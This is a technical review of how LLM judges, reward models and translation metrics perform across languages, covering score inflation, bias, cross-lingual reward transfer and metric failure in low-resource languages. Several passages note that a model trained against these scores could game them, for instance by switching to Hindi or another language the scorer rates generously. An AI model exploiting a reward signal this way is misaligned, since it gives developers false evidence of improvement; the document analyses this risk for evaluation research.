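An early multilingual test of an LLM judge found inflated scores. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's ratings with over 20,000 human judgments in English and eight other languages. Three annotators rated each text, using a scale of 0 to 2 for most criteria. GPT-4 usually gave a 2, even when the annotators disagreed. Annotators disagreed in about a quarter of the Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave those a 0 or 1. Japanese and Czech showed a similar pattern. On one task, GPT-4 did not lower its ratings of how natural Chinese and Japanese texts sounded even after the researchers shuffled 10% of the words.

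This is weak evidence about low-resource languages, since all nine languages are in class 4 or 5. The texts also came from an application built on GPT-4, so some of the inflation may have been self-preference. Most of the texts were good, which makes it hard to distinguish a judge that scores too high from an accurate one.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) avoided these problems by giving judges the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. Average scores differed between languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Newer judges showed the same pattern, with a range of about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and between 0.7 and 1.3 for Qwen3-32B, depending on the type of prompt. Both tended to give higher scores to languages with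 a smaller share of the web (Spearman correlations between −0.58 and −0.73). None of the 23 languages is below class 3, so the trend may not hold for lower-resource languages such as Yoruba.

In other studies, however, judges gave lower scores to text in low-resource languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites four such studies, including the consistency test by Fu and Liu. The task may explain the difference. A judge that can't follow a response may reject it when the task is to confirm a mathematical answer, but score it leniently when the task is to rate a chat response.

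Uncertainty seems to contribute to the inflation. When Zhou and colleagues sampled five judgments of the same response, two of the judges were less consistent in the languages they scored higher. Within a single language, however, reward models tended to give lower scores to chat responses that were harder for their underlying language models to predict. This may partly be an effect of length, since the measure of difficulty rises with it. Scores may therefore be higher overall in an unfamiliar language but lower for unfamiliar wording within it. The penalty on unfamiliar wording is the greater danger, because training mostly compares answers in the same language.

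A uniform rise in scores cancels out when training compares answers to one prompt in one language, but inflation can still do damage in other ways. If a judge gives full marks to nearly everything, all the responses in a GRPO group get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If the model can choose which language to answer in, it may learn to switch languages to raise its reward. Under a fixed threshold, weaker answers get through in the languages that the judge scores generously. Zhou and colleagues found that a separate correction for each language narrowed the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average, though such a correction can't separate answers that the judge scored identically.

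### Position and length

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. In each language, the judge had to choose between ten good answers and copies damaged in known ways, such as by dropping sentences or changing numbers. It saw each pair in both orders. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 48% of the time, compared with 63% to 67% in the other languages.

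Position bias was small everywhere. In Swahili, the original won 8 percentage points less often when it came first, and in English it won 7 points more often. The judge's reversals in Swahili therefore came mostly from instability, with only a slight bias towards the second position. Judging each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts removes many such errors.

Some copies were worse only because they repeated sentences. The judge preferred these padded copies in 3 of 40 English trials, 7 in Arabic, 7 in Swahili and 10 in Hindi. This suggests more length bias outside English, but the counts are too small to show whether the bias grows as a language's resources shrink.

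Larger studies disagree about whether LLM judges favour longer answers more than people do. Across the ten Indian languages in *PARIKSHA* (2024), the LLM judge chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the lengths differed by 40 to 100 words, and people did so slightly more often. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges in seven languages, including Yoruba, Urdu and Hindi, and found that ten of them favoured longer responses more than human annotators did. The size of the effect varied by language and by the criterion the judge was rating.

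### Self-preference

Mikhailov and colleagues also examined judges paired with response models from the same family, such as a GPT judge with a GPT writer. In nine of twelve such pairings, the judge favoured responses from its own family, particularly when rating naturalness and overall quality. The five best judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, also agreed least with human annotators on naturalness. Developers who want to keep translationese out of a model need good judgments of naturalness.

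Using a judge from another model family may not be enough to correct for self-preference. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, which is text the judge finds easy to predict. This held whether or not the judge had written the text, so self-preference may largely be a preference for familiar wording.

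That makes the bias hard to avoid in a language that only a few models can write. The models that write it best usually also read it best, so a developer is likely to use them both to write answers and to judge them. A weaker model from another family would be more independent but might not understand the answers. Even two strong models from different companies may have learned the language from much the same small pool of web pages and machine translations, in which case each model's wording will resemble the text the other was trained on. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes and judges the answers by design, and the preference can build up from one round to the next.

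## How well do reward models trained mostly on English work in other languages?

Reward models trained mostly on English preferences now rank answers in well-resourced languages almost as accurately as answers in English. Training on their scores also tends to improve models in those languages, though LLM judges measured most of the improvement. There is much less evidence on languages with little data, and hardly any of it comes from people who speak them.

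### A translated test in 23 languages

RewardBench, the standard English test, gives two responses to each prompt, one of which people have confirmed as better. For *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated it into 23 other languages with Google Translate. They removed prompts that make sense only in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon", leaving about 2,870 pairs per language on chat, safety and reasoning. A model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

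All of the models did worse than on the English original. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for LLM judges and more than 8% for both conventional reward models and models trained with DPO, whose own probabilities can serve as reward scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 83.5%. The best conventional reward model, URM-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 76.2%, but its accuracy ranged from 79.8% in Spanish to 64.0% in Hebrew. Compared with English, it lost 21 points on ordinary chat and only 7 on reasoning.

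Some of the gap comes from errors introduced by translating the test. When Gureja and colleagues retranslated it with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker system than Google Translate, the models' accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower. Google Translate's own errors presumably lowered accuracy too. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the English labels on 80% to 87% of sampled pairs before a clean-up and 94% to 98% afterwards. The later figures are less independent because the researchers discussed disagreements with the annotators.

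Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more data, but the benchmark covers only classes 3 to 5 in Joshi and colleagues' scheme. Within that range, the amount of data explains only part of the variation. Portuguese and Persian are both in class 4, but accuracy averaged over all the models was about 70% in Portuguese and 64% in Persian, the lowest of the 23 languages.

The benchmark also includes pairs of German and Chinese translations that people rated. GPT-4o picked the better English-to-German translation 95% of the time when the ratings were far apart, but only 61% of the time when they were close. A model can therefore score well overall and still be weak on close comparisons, which matter most in training.

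### What translated pairs leave out

M-RewardBench measures whether a model applies English labels to translated text. If Indonesian speakers would prefer a different answer from the one English speakers chose, a model that agrees with the Indonesian speakers loses points. Gureja and colleagues found some such reversals in preference, but the benchmark does not test for them.

The benchmark also can't test for natural style. Both responses in each pair were translated with Google Translate, so a reward model that prefers translationese to native wording doesn't score any lower. The researchers also removed questions about rhyme, spelling and grammar that don't translate, which eliminated many of the items that require knowledge of a particular language.

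*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) is a test that relies less on translation. Its five main subsets together cover 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician. One has questions about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order, and another tests whether models penalise stray words from a different language. The chat subset uses conversations that people wrote and ranked.

Ten of the 12 models tested scored below 70%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open reward model, did best with 76.2%, followed by GPT-4 with 74.6%. Son and colleagues call a language low-resource if it makes up no more than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large web archive. Average accuracy in these languages was 12.8% lower than in English on the questions about rhymes and word order, and 18.4% lower on safety. Accuracy on reasoning showed the opposite trend, probably because the model that wrote the wrong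 solutions made more obvious mistakes in low-resource languages. The chat subset, the only one based on human preferences, contains no low-resource languages.

### Smaller score gaps across 122 languages

A separate part of MM-Eval covers the 122 language versions of the Belebele reading dataset, with the same 50 items in each. The good response is a coherent reading test, and the bad one combines a passage, question and answer options from different tests. For each language $i$, Son and colleagues calculated the gap $\Delta S_i$ between a model's average scores for good and bad responses. Their Language Consistency Index compares the gaps in all $N$ languages with the largest one:

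$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}$$

If the gap is 4 points in English, 3 in Turkish and 1 in Amharic, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.67. Proprietary judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while open judges and reward models rarely scored above 0.6.

The three models that the study examined most closely tended to score good responses lower and bad responses higher in languages with fewer resources, which narrowed the gap between them. This may help explain why some studies find inflated scores in low-resource languages and others find deflated ones, since the result depends on how good the responses are. Prometheus 2, an open judge, gave one good reading test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, on the grounds that the question had nothing to do with the passage. It gave a scrambled test 1 in English and 5 in Amharic.

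Random error is more likely to reverse a ranking when the gap between the scores is smaller. Suppose the random error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. A model with an average gap of 4 points will rank the good response first 98% of the time, and a model with an average gap of 1 point will do so only 69% of the time.

Son and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had five reward models choose the best of 32 solutions to competition mathematics problems in several languages. The models' ranking on MM-Eval closely matched their success at this task ($R^2 = 0.85$), while their rankings on RewardBench and M-RewardBench had almost no relation to it. This is a reason to be cautious about M-RewardBench, but with only five models and one type of task, it is not strong evidence that MM-Eval predicts success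 more generally.

### Recent scores and mR3

Scores have risen considerably since 2024. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of newer models on both benchmarks, and *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested two more on M-RewardBench. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Type | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | general model | 81.1 | 69.9 |
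| M-Prometheus 14B | judge trained in 6 languages | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual 49B | reward model trained in 13 languages | 89.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | general model | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | general model | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| mR3 14B | reward model trained in 72 languages | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | reward model trained on English preferences | 88.2 | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | general model | 90.8 | – |

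Skywork-Reward-V2 is within a point of mR3 on M-RewardBench, even though its preference data is all in English. The gap between English and other languages has also become small on this test, with mR3 14B scoring 90.8% on the English original and averaging only 1.6 points lower in the other 23 languages. However, a high score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a high score on the other, as Nemotron-Multilingual shows.

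mR3 is a reasoning reward model. It reads a task, one or more responses and a rubric (a written set of scoring criteria), then writes out its reasoning and a short explanation before it gives a score. The rubric can come from a person or a model, and the score can be a grade, a choice between two responses or a yes/no verdict.

To train it, Anugraha and colleagues collected over 3 million examples in 125 languages from public datasets of human preferences, exam questions, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics for datasets that had none. A teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged each example three times: once entirely in English, once with the rubric in the example's language, and once with both the rubric and the reasoning in that language. The researchers kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B could not solve it consistently. From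 the remaining 441,000 examples they selected 100,000 in 72 languages, favouring the hard ones. They then trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and verdicts, starting with the easiest examples and ending with the hardest.

This filter keeps many wrong verdicts out of the training data. It also removes every example that the teacher could judge in English but not in the example's own language, so mR3 is not trained on the cases where its teacher's knowledge of the language was too weak. Training raised the accuracy of the base model, Qwen3 14B, by only 0.7 points on M-RewardBench and 1.7 on MM-Eval. The model still did best with the rubric and reasoning in English, though it improved most when reasoning in the example's language.

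### Why English preferences might carry over

A conventional reward model is a language model with a small extra layer on top. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h(x,y)$, and the extra layer multiplies these by learned weights $w$ to produce a score. The difference between two responses' scores is therefore:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = w \cdot \big(h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)\big)$$

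If a multilingual base model represents a Spanish answer much as it represents the same answer in English, weights learned from pairs of English answers should rank the Spanish pairs the same way. A shift that affects all Spanish text equally doesn't change the ranking, because it changes both answers' scores by the same amount.

The argument assumes that the base model understands the language well enough to represent the difference between a good answer and a bad one. If it understands little Amharic, $h(x,y_1)$ and $h(x,y_2)$ may be nearly the same, and the score difference will be small and noisy. This would produce the narrow gaps seen in MM-Eval. The argument also assumes that an answer that is better in English is still better in translation. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), who made this argument for reward models in *Reuse Your Rewards*, consider that a mild assumption for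 most tasks but expect it to fail more often where culture matters.

### Two transfer experiments from 2024

Wu and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They used each one to improve summarisation in the other five languages, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n. A smaller experiment used best-of-n for dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. Raters compared each resulting model with its earlier version, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

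In the best case, native or advanced speakers preferred the improved model in over 70% of comparisons. The researchers could afford human ratings for only some language pairs, with 100 or 250 comparisons each. With 100 comparisons, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. The LLM judges, GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L, also rated the improved model higher in most settings. In English and Spanish, they agreed with the human raters on 59% to 69% of individual comparisons, about as often as people agree with each other on such tasks.

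Across all 30 pairs of different languages, best-of-n summaries won 58.8% of comparisons judged by PaLM-2-L. They won 57.5% when the researchers translated the ratings and trained a reward model in the target language, so translation brought no benefit. Occasionally a reward model from another language beat one trained on original ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish reward model may learn to give higher scores to particular Spanish words, which a model writing in Spanish can exploit. The direct evidence for this is slight, since word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model worked in its own language and 63% when it worked in another.

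The reward models were useful despite modest accuracy. Some of the dialogue reward models did worse than a simple rule based on length. Accuracy in a target language was also a poor predictor of how much a reward model would improve a model there, with a rank correlation of only 0.1 for summaries. All six languages are in class 4 or 5, so the study did not test transfer to a low-resource language.

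Later that year, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) at the Korean university KAIST reached a stronger conclusion in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, calling English a "lingua franca" for reward models. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They tested the models on translations of RewardBench. The table shows the English reward model's lead, in points, over the one trained in the test language.

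| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +3.2 | +0.9 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | +2.8 | +1.1 |

The English-trained reward model scored higher in every comparison between 3-billion-parameter models, but its lead nearly disappeared at 7 billion. Its higher average in Chinese came from reasoning items, many of which involve code. On ordinary Chinese chat, the English-trained Llama version was right 54.7% of the time, not much better than guessing, compared with 68.7% for the reward model trained in Chinese.

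Because the non-English training data was machine-translated, the experiment shows that original English labels can be better than translated copies, but not that they are better than labels from Korean or Chinese speakers. Hong and colleagues instead attribute the English lead to how training changes the base model's internal representations. They gave each reward model the same texts in five languages and found that English training changed these representations least, while training in other languages tended to make them more alike. That explanation fits the results, but damage from translation could have produced the same ranking.

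They also used the reward models to label Qwen2.5 7B's responses to 10,000 prompts, then trained Qwen on those labels with DPO. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and no people rated them. Labels from the English reward model raised the win rate by up to 9.3 points and did at least as well as labels from the target-language reward model in all four languages.

### CroCo and the move to smaller languages

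CroCo, the 2026 study by Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, tests the same idea with a much stronger reward model and includes some lower-resource languages. A model writes 64 responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2 scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the winner of a preference pair. The loser, $y_l$, is the response whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean:

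$$y_l = \arg\min_y \big|\,r(x,y) - (\mu_x - 2\sigma_x)\,\big|$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 64 scores. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 6, the loser is the response with the score closest to −2. Earlier work on English found that choosing the loser this way trains a better model than using the lowest-scoring response. DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

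Zhang and colleagues applied the method to EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model in English, Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, using 20,000 prompts they machine-translated from English. They trained EuroLLM separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and used Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish only for testing.

Gains were small on tests with answer keys, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, trained separately or together), with changes ranging from −1.3 to +3.6 points. In the three languages used only for testing, it gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points on average. The Aya model hardly changed, with differences between −0.5 and +0.6 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on translated answers was much more harmful and lowered scores by up to 11.3 points.

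Open-ended answers improved more clearly. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Magistral Small, compared each tuned model with its original. The study's abstract reports that the tuned models won 28 of 30 comparisons, while its detailed results for the seven main languages show 26 of 28. With Qwen as the judge, the tuned EuroLLM beat its original 54% to 58% of the time, and the tuned Aya did so 55% to 66% of the time. With Magistral, EuroLLM's win rates were lower, at 51% to 57%, and Aya became slightly worse in Danish and English. Standard errors were as high as 2.7 points, so several of these wins are too narrow to count individually.

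The two judges may disagree because Skywork-Reward-V2 is built on a Qwen model. Training may have moved the models towards features that Qwen models rate highly, which would raise their scores from a Qwen judge. But Magistral is the weaker judge, with 78.9% on M-RewardBench, so it may have missed real improvements.

The tuned EuroLLM also beat the original model in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. This is the study's most relevant result for low-resource languages, but it covers only one model and four European languages in Latin script. Irish is in class 2, well above languages with virtually no text. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how accurately the reward model ranks responses in these four languages, and M-RewardBench includes none of them. They also acknowledge having no human ratings.

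In the offline training described above, the reward model labelled all the pairs before training began. In online training, it scores new responses that the language model generates as it trains. On Danish tests, offline training raised EuroLLM's average by about 0.6 points, while online training left it within 0.2 points of its starting level. Zhang and colleagues suspect that online training amplified the reward model's biases. But they tried only one online method in one language, and they used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, so the smaller sample could also be responsible.

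### Gains with and without human raters

Anugraha and colleagues also tested mR3 as a source of training labels. They used its labels to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on responses that other models had written. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the rubrics and mR3's reasoning but did not see the trained model's answers. The table separates the kinds of evidence for improvement after training.

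| Study | Human ratings of answers | LLM judges | Answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | over 70% wins in the best case | gains in most language pairs | – |
| Hong and colleagues | – | up to +9.3 points | – |
| Anugraha and colleagues | – | +6.1 points across 23 languages | +3.8 on regional knowledge, +1.6 to +5.1 on mathematics |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | 26 wins in 28 | −1.3 to +3.6 for EuroLLM, −0.5 to +0.6 for Aya |

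LLM judges and tests with answer keys can rank reward models differently. Anugraha and colleagues repeated their training with Nemotron-Multilingual as the reward model instead of mR3. Their judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the Nemotron-trained model a win rate of 47.0% against GPT-4.1 mini's own answers, compared with 45.2% for the mR3-trained model. But the mR3-trained model was more accurate on all four tests with answer keys.

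The results scored against answer keys cover the most languages, with 44 for regional knowledge and up to 55 for mathematics. A judge's preferences are unlikely to explain these results, but they are averages, so a loss in a few low-resource languages could go unnoticed. They also measure whether an answer is correct, and a model can improve at that while its written Welsh gets worse. The only human ratings of trained models' answers are for languages with plenty of data. For Irish, Maltese and Welsh, the evidence that answers improved comes from LLM judges whose accuracy in those languages the study did not check.

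## Do translation quality scores still track human ratings in low-resource languages?

Translation quality scores are less reliable in low-resource languages, where some learned metrics no longer correlate even with each other. LLM judges from 2026 agree with human raters much better than older metrics do, but that result is an average over several languages, few of which are low-resource.

Translation has the longest record of testing learned scores against human ratings. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has collected human ratings of competing systems for over a decade, and researchers train metrics on the old ratings and test them on the new ones. No comparable record exists for chat answers in Irish or Yoruba. Researchers also use translation scores to select training data. In one case, they kept only the Swahili mathematics problems that met a quality estimation (QE) cut-off.

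### How developers train a learned metric

A learned metric usually starts from an encoder, a pre-trained language model that turns text into lists of numbers. COMET-22, a widely used reference-based metric, encodes the source, the translation and a human reference, and a small network on top converts the results into a score. The training data are direct assessments, in which people rate translations from 0 to 100. Because some raters are stricter than others, developers often subtract each rater's average and divide by that rater's standard deviation to get a normalised rating $z$. Training then minimises the squared error over $N$ rated translations:

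$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(s_i,t_i,r_i) - z_i\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the metric, $s_i$ the source, $t_i$ the translation and $r_i$ the reference. CometKiwi-22 is a QE metric because it does not use $r_i$. xCOMET also predicts which words are wrong and how serious each error is.

MetricX-25 replaces the usual encoder with a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), the developers trained MetricX-25 first on normalised direct assessments, then on a mix of raw assessments and MQM scores. For MQM scores, annotators mark individual errors and typically deduct one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

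A learned metric can fail in a new language because its encoder wasn't trained on that language, or because what it learned from ratings in other languages doesn't apply to the new one. COMET-22 and xCOMET use versions of XLM-RoBERTa, whose training text covers about 100 languages, including Marathi and Hausa but not Bhojpuri, Maasai or Fongbe.

The ratings cover far fewer languages. COMET-22's ratings come from the WMT tasks of 2017 to 2019 and the MLQE-PE dataset. Most are for translation between English and either Chinese or a European language. MLQE-PE includes Nepali and Sinhala, but only as source languages, so people rated translations into English, not into Nepali or Sinhala.

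### When metrics stop agreeing with each other

Before the human ratings for 2025 were ready, the WMT organisers published a provisional ranking based on automatic scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, with MetricX-24 and xCOMET. It also used CometKiwi where human references existed. Turkish and Marathi had no references, so every score for those languages was a QE score.

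The published scores show correlation collapse, a fall towards zero in the correlation between metrics. For English to Turkish, xCOMET's average scores for 31 systems correlate with the GPT-4.1 judge's at 0.95. For English to Marathi, with 30 systems, the correlation is −0.03. Marathi has over 80 million speakers but is only in class 2 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme. Six of the Marathi systems show what went wrong:

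| System | GPT-4.1 judge | Command A judge | MetricX-24 | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.7 | 68.1 | −6.2 | 0.222 |
| Claude 4 | 76.2 | 67.2 | −7.2 | 0.193 |
| TowerPlus 9B | 7.7 | 63.0 | −7.7 | 0.277 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 10.9 | 52.5 | −9.2 | 0.225 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 15.3 | 47.0 | −11.8 | 0.199 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.5 | 25.0 | −17.9 | 0.146 |

Higher is better in every column. TowerPlus 9B has the highest xCOMET score of all 30 systems and the lowest score from GPT-4.1.

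The likely cause is output in the wrong language. Kocmi and colleagues call this a common pitfall for QE metrics, which may score fluent text highly whatever its language, so they named the target language in the judges' prompt. TowerPlus and EuroLLM do not officially support Marathi, and they may have written Hindi instead, which they do support and which uses the same script. If so, a model trained on xCOMET's scores could raise its reward by answering in Hindi.

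The correlation rises to 0.46 without TowerPlus 9B and the two EuroLLM models, so one type of failure accounts for much of the drop, but the two metrics still agree far less than in Turkish. MetricX-24's correlation with GPT-4.1 falls less, from 0.95 in Turkish to 0.78 in Marathi. XLM-RoBERTa's training text includes Marathi, so training the encoder on a language is evidently not enough to make a metric reliable.

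Disagreement between two metrics doesn't show which of them disagrees with people. It does limit how good both can be. If two metrics correlate with human ratings at $a$ and $b$, the correlation between them, $r$, must satisfy

$$r \ge ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

GPT-4.1 and xCOMET scores for Marathi correlate at $r = -0.03$, so at least one of the two metrics correlates with human ratings at no more than 0.70. If GPT-4.1's correlation with human ratings were 0.95, xCOMET's could be no higher than about 0.29. The same limit would apply to GPT-4.1 if xCOMET's correlation were 0.95, so only ratings from Marathi speakers could show which metric is unreliable.

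Agreement between metrics is also weak evidence that they track human ratings. Kocmi and colleagues point out that learned metrics often correlate highly with one another, and many were trained on the same ratings.

### A few bad translations can create a high correlation

In English to Egyptian Arabic translation, the agreement between CometKiwi and the GPT-4.1 judge comes mostly from a few very bad systems. The correlation between their scores is 0.76 across all 37 systems, but falls to 0.34 without the five at the bottom of the combined ranking.

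GPT-4.1 gave two of those five, Mistral 7B and TowerPlus 9B, scores of 23 and 27 out of 100, compared with an average of 63. CometKiwi also ranked them last. The two metrics often disagree on the other systems. For example, GPT-4.1 gave its highest score to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which CometKiwi ranked in the middle.

The worst outputs can inflate the correlation between a metric and human ratings, so a developer should check whether the correlation remains when those outputs are removed.

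### Why the organisers fell back on chrF++

For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages in the test with the least data, Kocmi and colleagues dropped both the learned metrics and the LLM judges and ranked the systems on chrF++ alone. Nobody had established that the learned metrics or LLM judges were reliable in either language, and good human references were available.

The simpler chrF, on which chrF++ builds, compares a translation with a reference by counting the sequences of up to six characters that they share:

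$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. The constants give $R$ more weight. chrF++ also counts matching single words and word pairs. Neither metric needs training data in the language, and neither can give a high score to fluent text unrelated to the reference.

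Metrics that match words against a reference translation give a correct translation a low score if it uses different words. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) gives an example from METEOR, an older metric of this kind. Two native speakers rated Google Translate's Wolof versions of 50 English sentences, and METEOR's scores correlated with their ratings of meaning at only 0.12.

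Some acceptable translations had a different word order from the reference. Others used French loanwords such as *pied* ("foot") where the reference had a Wolof word. Character matching handles word endings better, but it can't match a loanword to its Wolof synonym. With 50 sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.39, so the true correlation could be modest or zero. All the translations also came from one system, which probably narrowed the range of quality and lowered the correlation.

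Kocmi and colleagues knew of these limits and warned that earlier studies had repeatedly found chrF++ to correlate poorly with human judgments.

### What the human ratings showed in 2025

Lavie and colleagues tested 48 automatic scorers on up to 16 translation directions. Scorers based on character matching agreed with human ratings better than the organisers had expected. In most directions, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

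At the system level, Lavie and colleagues measured soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of translation systems, they calculated a $p$-value, a measure of how confidently one can call the first system better, once from the human scores and once from the metric's. The metric's accuracy on that pair is

$$1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|$$

If the human scores give 0.02 and the metric's scores give 0.30, the accuracy is 0.72. The final figure is the average accuracy over all pairs of systems.

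At the segment level, they compared pairs of translations of the same source paragraph and counted how often the metric's scores and the annotator's ratings gave the same result (first better, first worse or tied). This comparison is close to the within-prompt ranking that training depends on. They treated small differences in a metric's scores as ties, with a separate threshold for each metric. The table gives averages over the 14 translation directions that had reference translations, one of which was English to Bhojpuri.

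| Scorer | What it uses | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | source, translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | source, translation | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | translation, reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | source, translation, reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | source, translation | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| CometKiwi-22 | source, translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-cand | translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
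| Sentinel-src | source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Three of the 48 scorers covered only three translation directions. Of the other 45, GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems, but it did worse than chrF at the segment level. The two Sentinel metrics are a useful baseline because, by design, they lack information needed to judge a translation. Sentinel-cand doesn't use the source text, so it can't assess whether a translation is accurate, yet it slightly outperformed both GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi on individual paragraphs.

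Sentinel-src gives every translation of a paragraph the same score, so it always predicts a tie. Its segment accuracy of 0.193 means that annotators tied about 19% of pairs. Picking a winner at random would be right for about 40% of pairs, only nine points below GPT-4.1's accuracy. Claude 4 did worse than random, possibly because LLM judges tend to give round scores, which produce many ties where annotators saw a difference. The calibration can't break these ties because it only turns small differences into ties.

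CometKiwi ranked systems barely better than Sentinel-src did. The learned metrics did poorly partly because some developers had tuned their translation systems to those same metrics. Excluding these systems raises COMET-22's system-level accuracy from 0.709 to 0.770, but CometKiwi's reaches only 0.551.

Lavie and colleagues don't fully explain why character matching did so well. The source texts were harder than in previous years, and the translations varied more in quality. The segments were also whole paragraphs, while developers had mostly trained the learned metrics on single sentences. These changes affected all the languages, so the poor segment-level results are not simply a low-resource problem.

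### What can be inferred about Maasai

English to Maasai had no references when the evaluation began, so Lavie and colleagues averaged its results with those for English to Italian, the other direction without references. GPT-4.1's average system-level accuracy on the two was 0.725. If it was as accurate in Italian as in the 14 other directions, its accuracy in Maasai was only about 0.60, not far above the 0.5 scored by Sentinel-src, which doesn't use the translations at all. The Maasai figure could be higher if GPT-4.1 was less accurate in Italian, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole drop from the other 14 directions.

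GPT-4.1's segment-level accuracy was slightly higher on this language pair, at 0.496, but ties were also more common. A metric that always predicted a tie would have scored 0.333 here, compared with 0.193 in the other directions, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence of better judgment.

The WMT25 task also invited researchers to submit test sets designed to expose weaknesses in metrics. Lavie and colleagues conclude from these test sets that current metrics correlate poorly with human judgments in low-resource languages.

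### Metrics built for African languages

One response is to collect human ratings in these languages. Wang, Adelani and colleagues released AfriCOMET in 2023, along with human ratings of translations in 13 African languages. They simplified the MQM guidelines because the full version is hard for non-specialists to apply. They trained AfriCOMET on ratings from well-resourced languages, but used an encoder that had been further trained on African text. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.441, which was the best result for African languages at the time but still modest.

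SSA-COMET followed in 2025, with about 73,000 human annotations of translations involving African languages. In the paper's own tests, it clearly outperformed AfriCOMET and was competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest LLM judge tested. A small metric can therefore come close to a much larger general model when it has enough ratings from speakers. But most low-resource languages are unlikely to get anywhere near 73,000 annotations, and because the translated texts were news articles, the results may not hold for other kinds of text.

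### Newer judges at WMT26

LLM judges improved considerably in the following year's test, whose results came out in October 2026. Tencent's Hunyuan team reproduces the main figures in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on its translation models:

| Scorer | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
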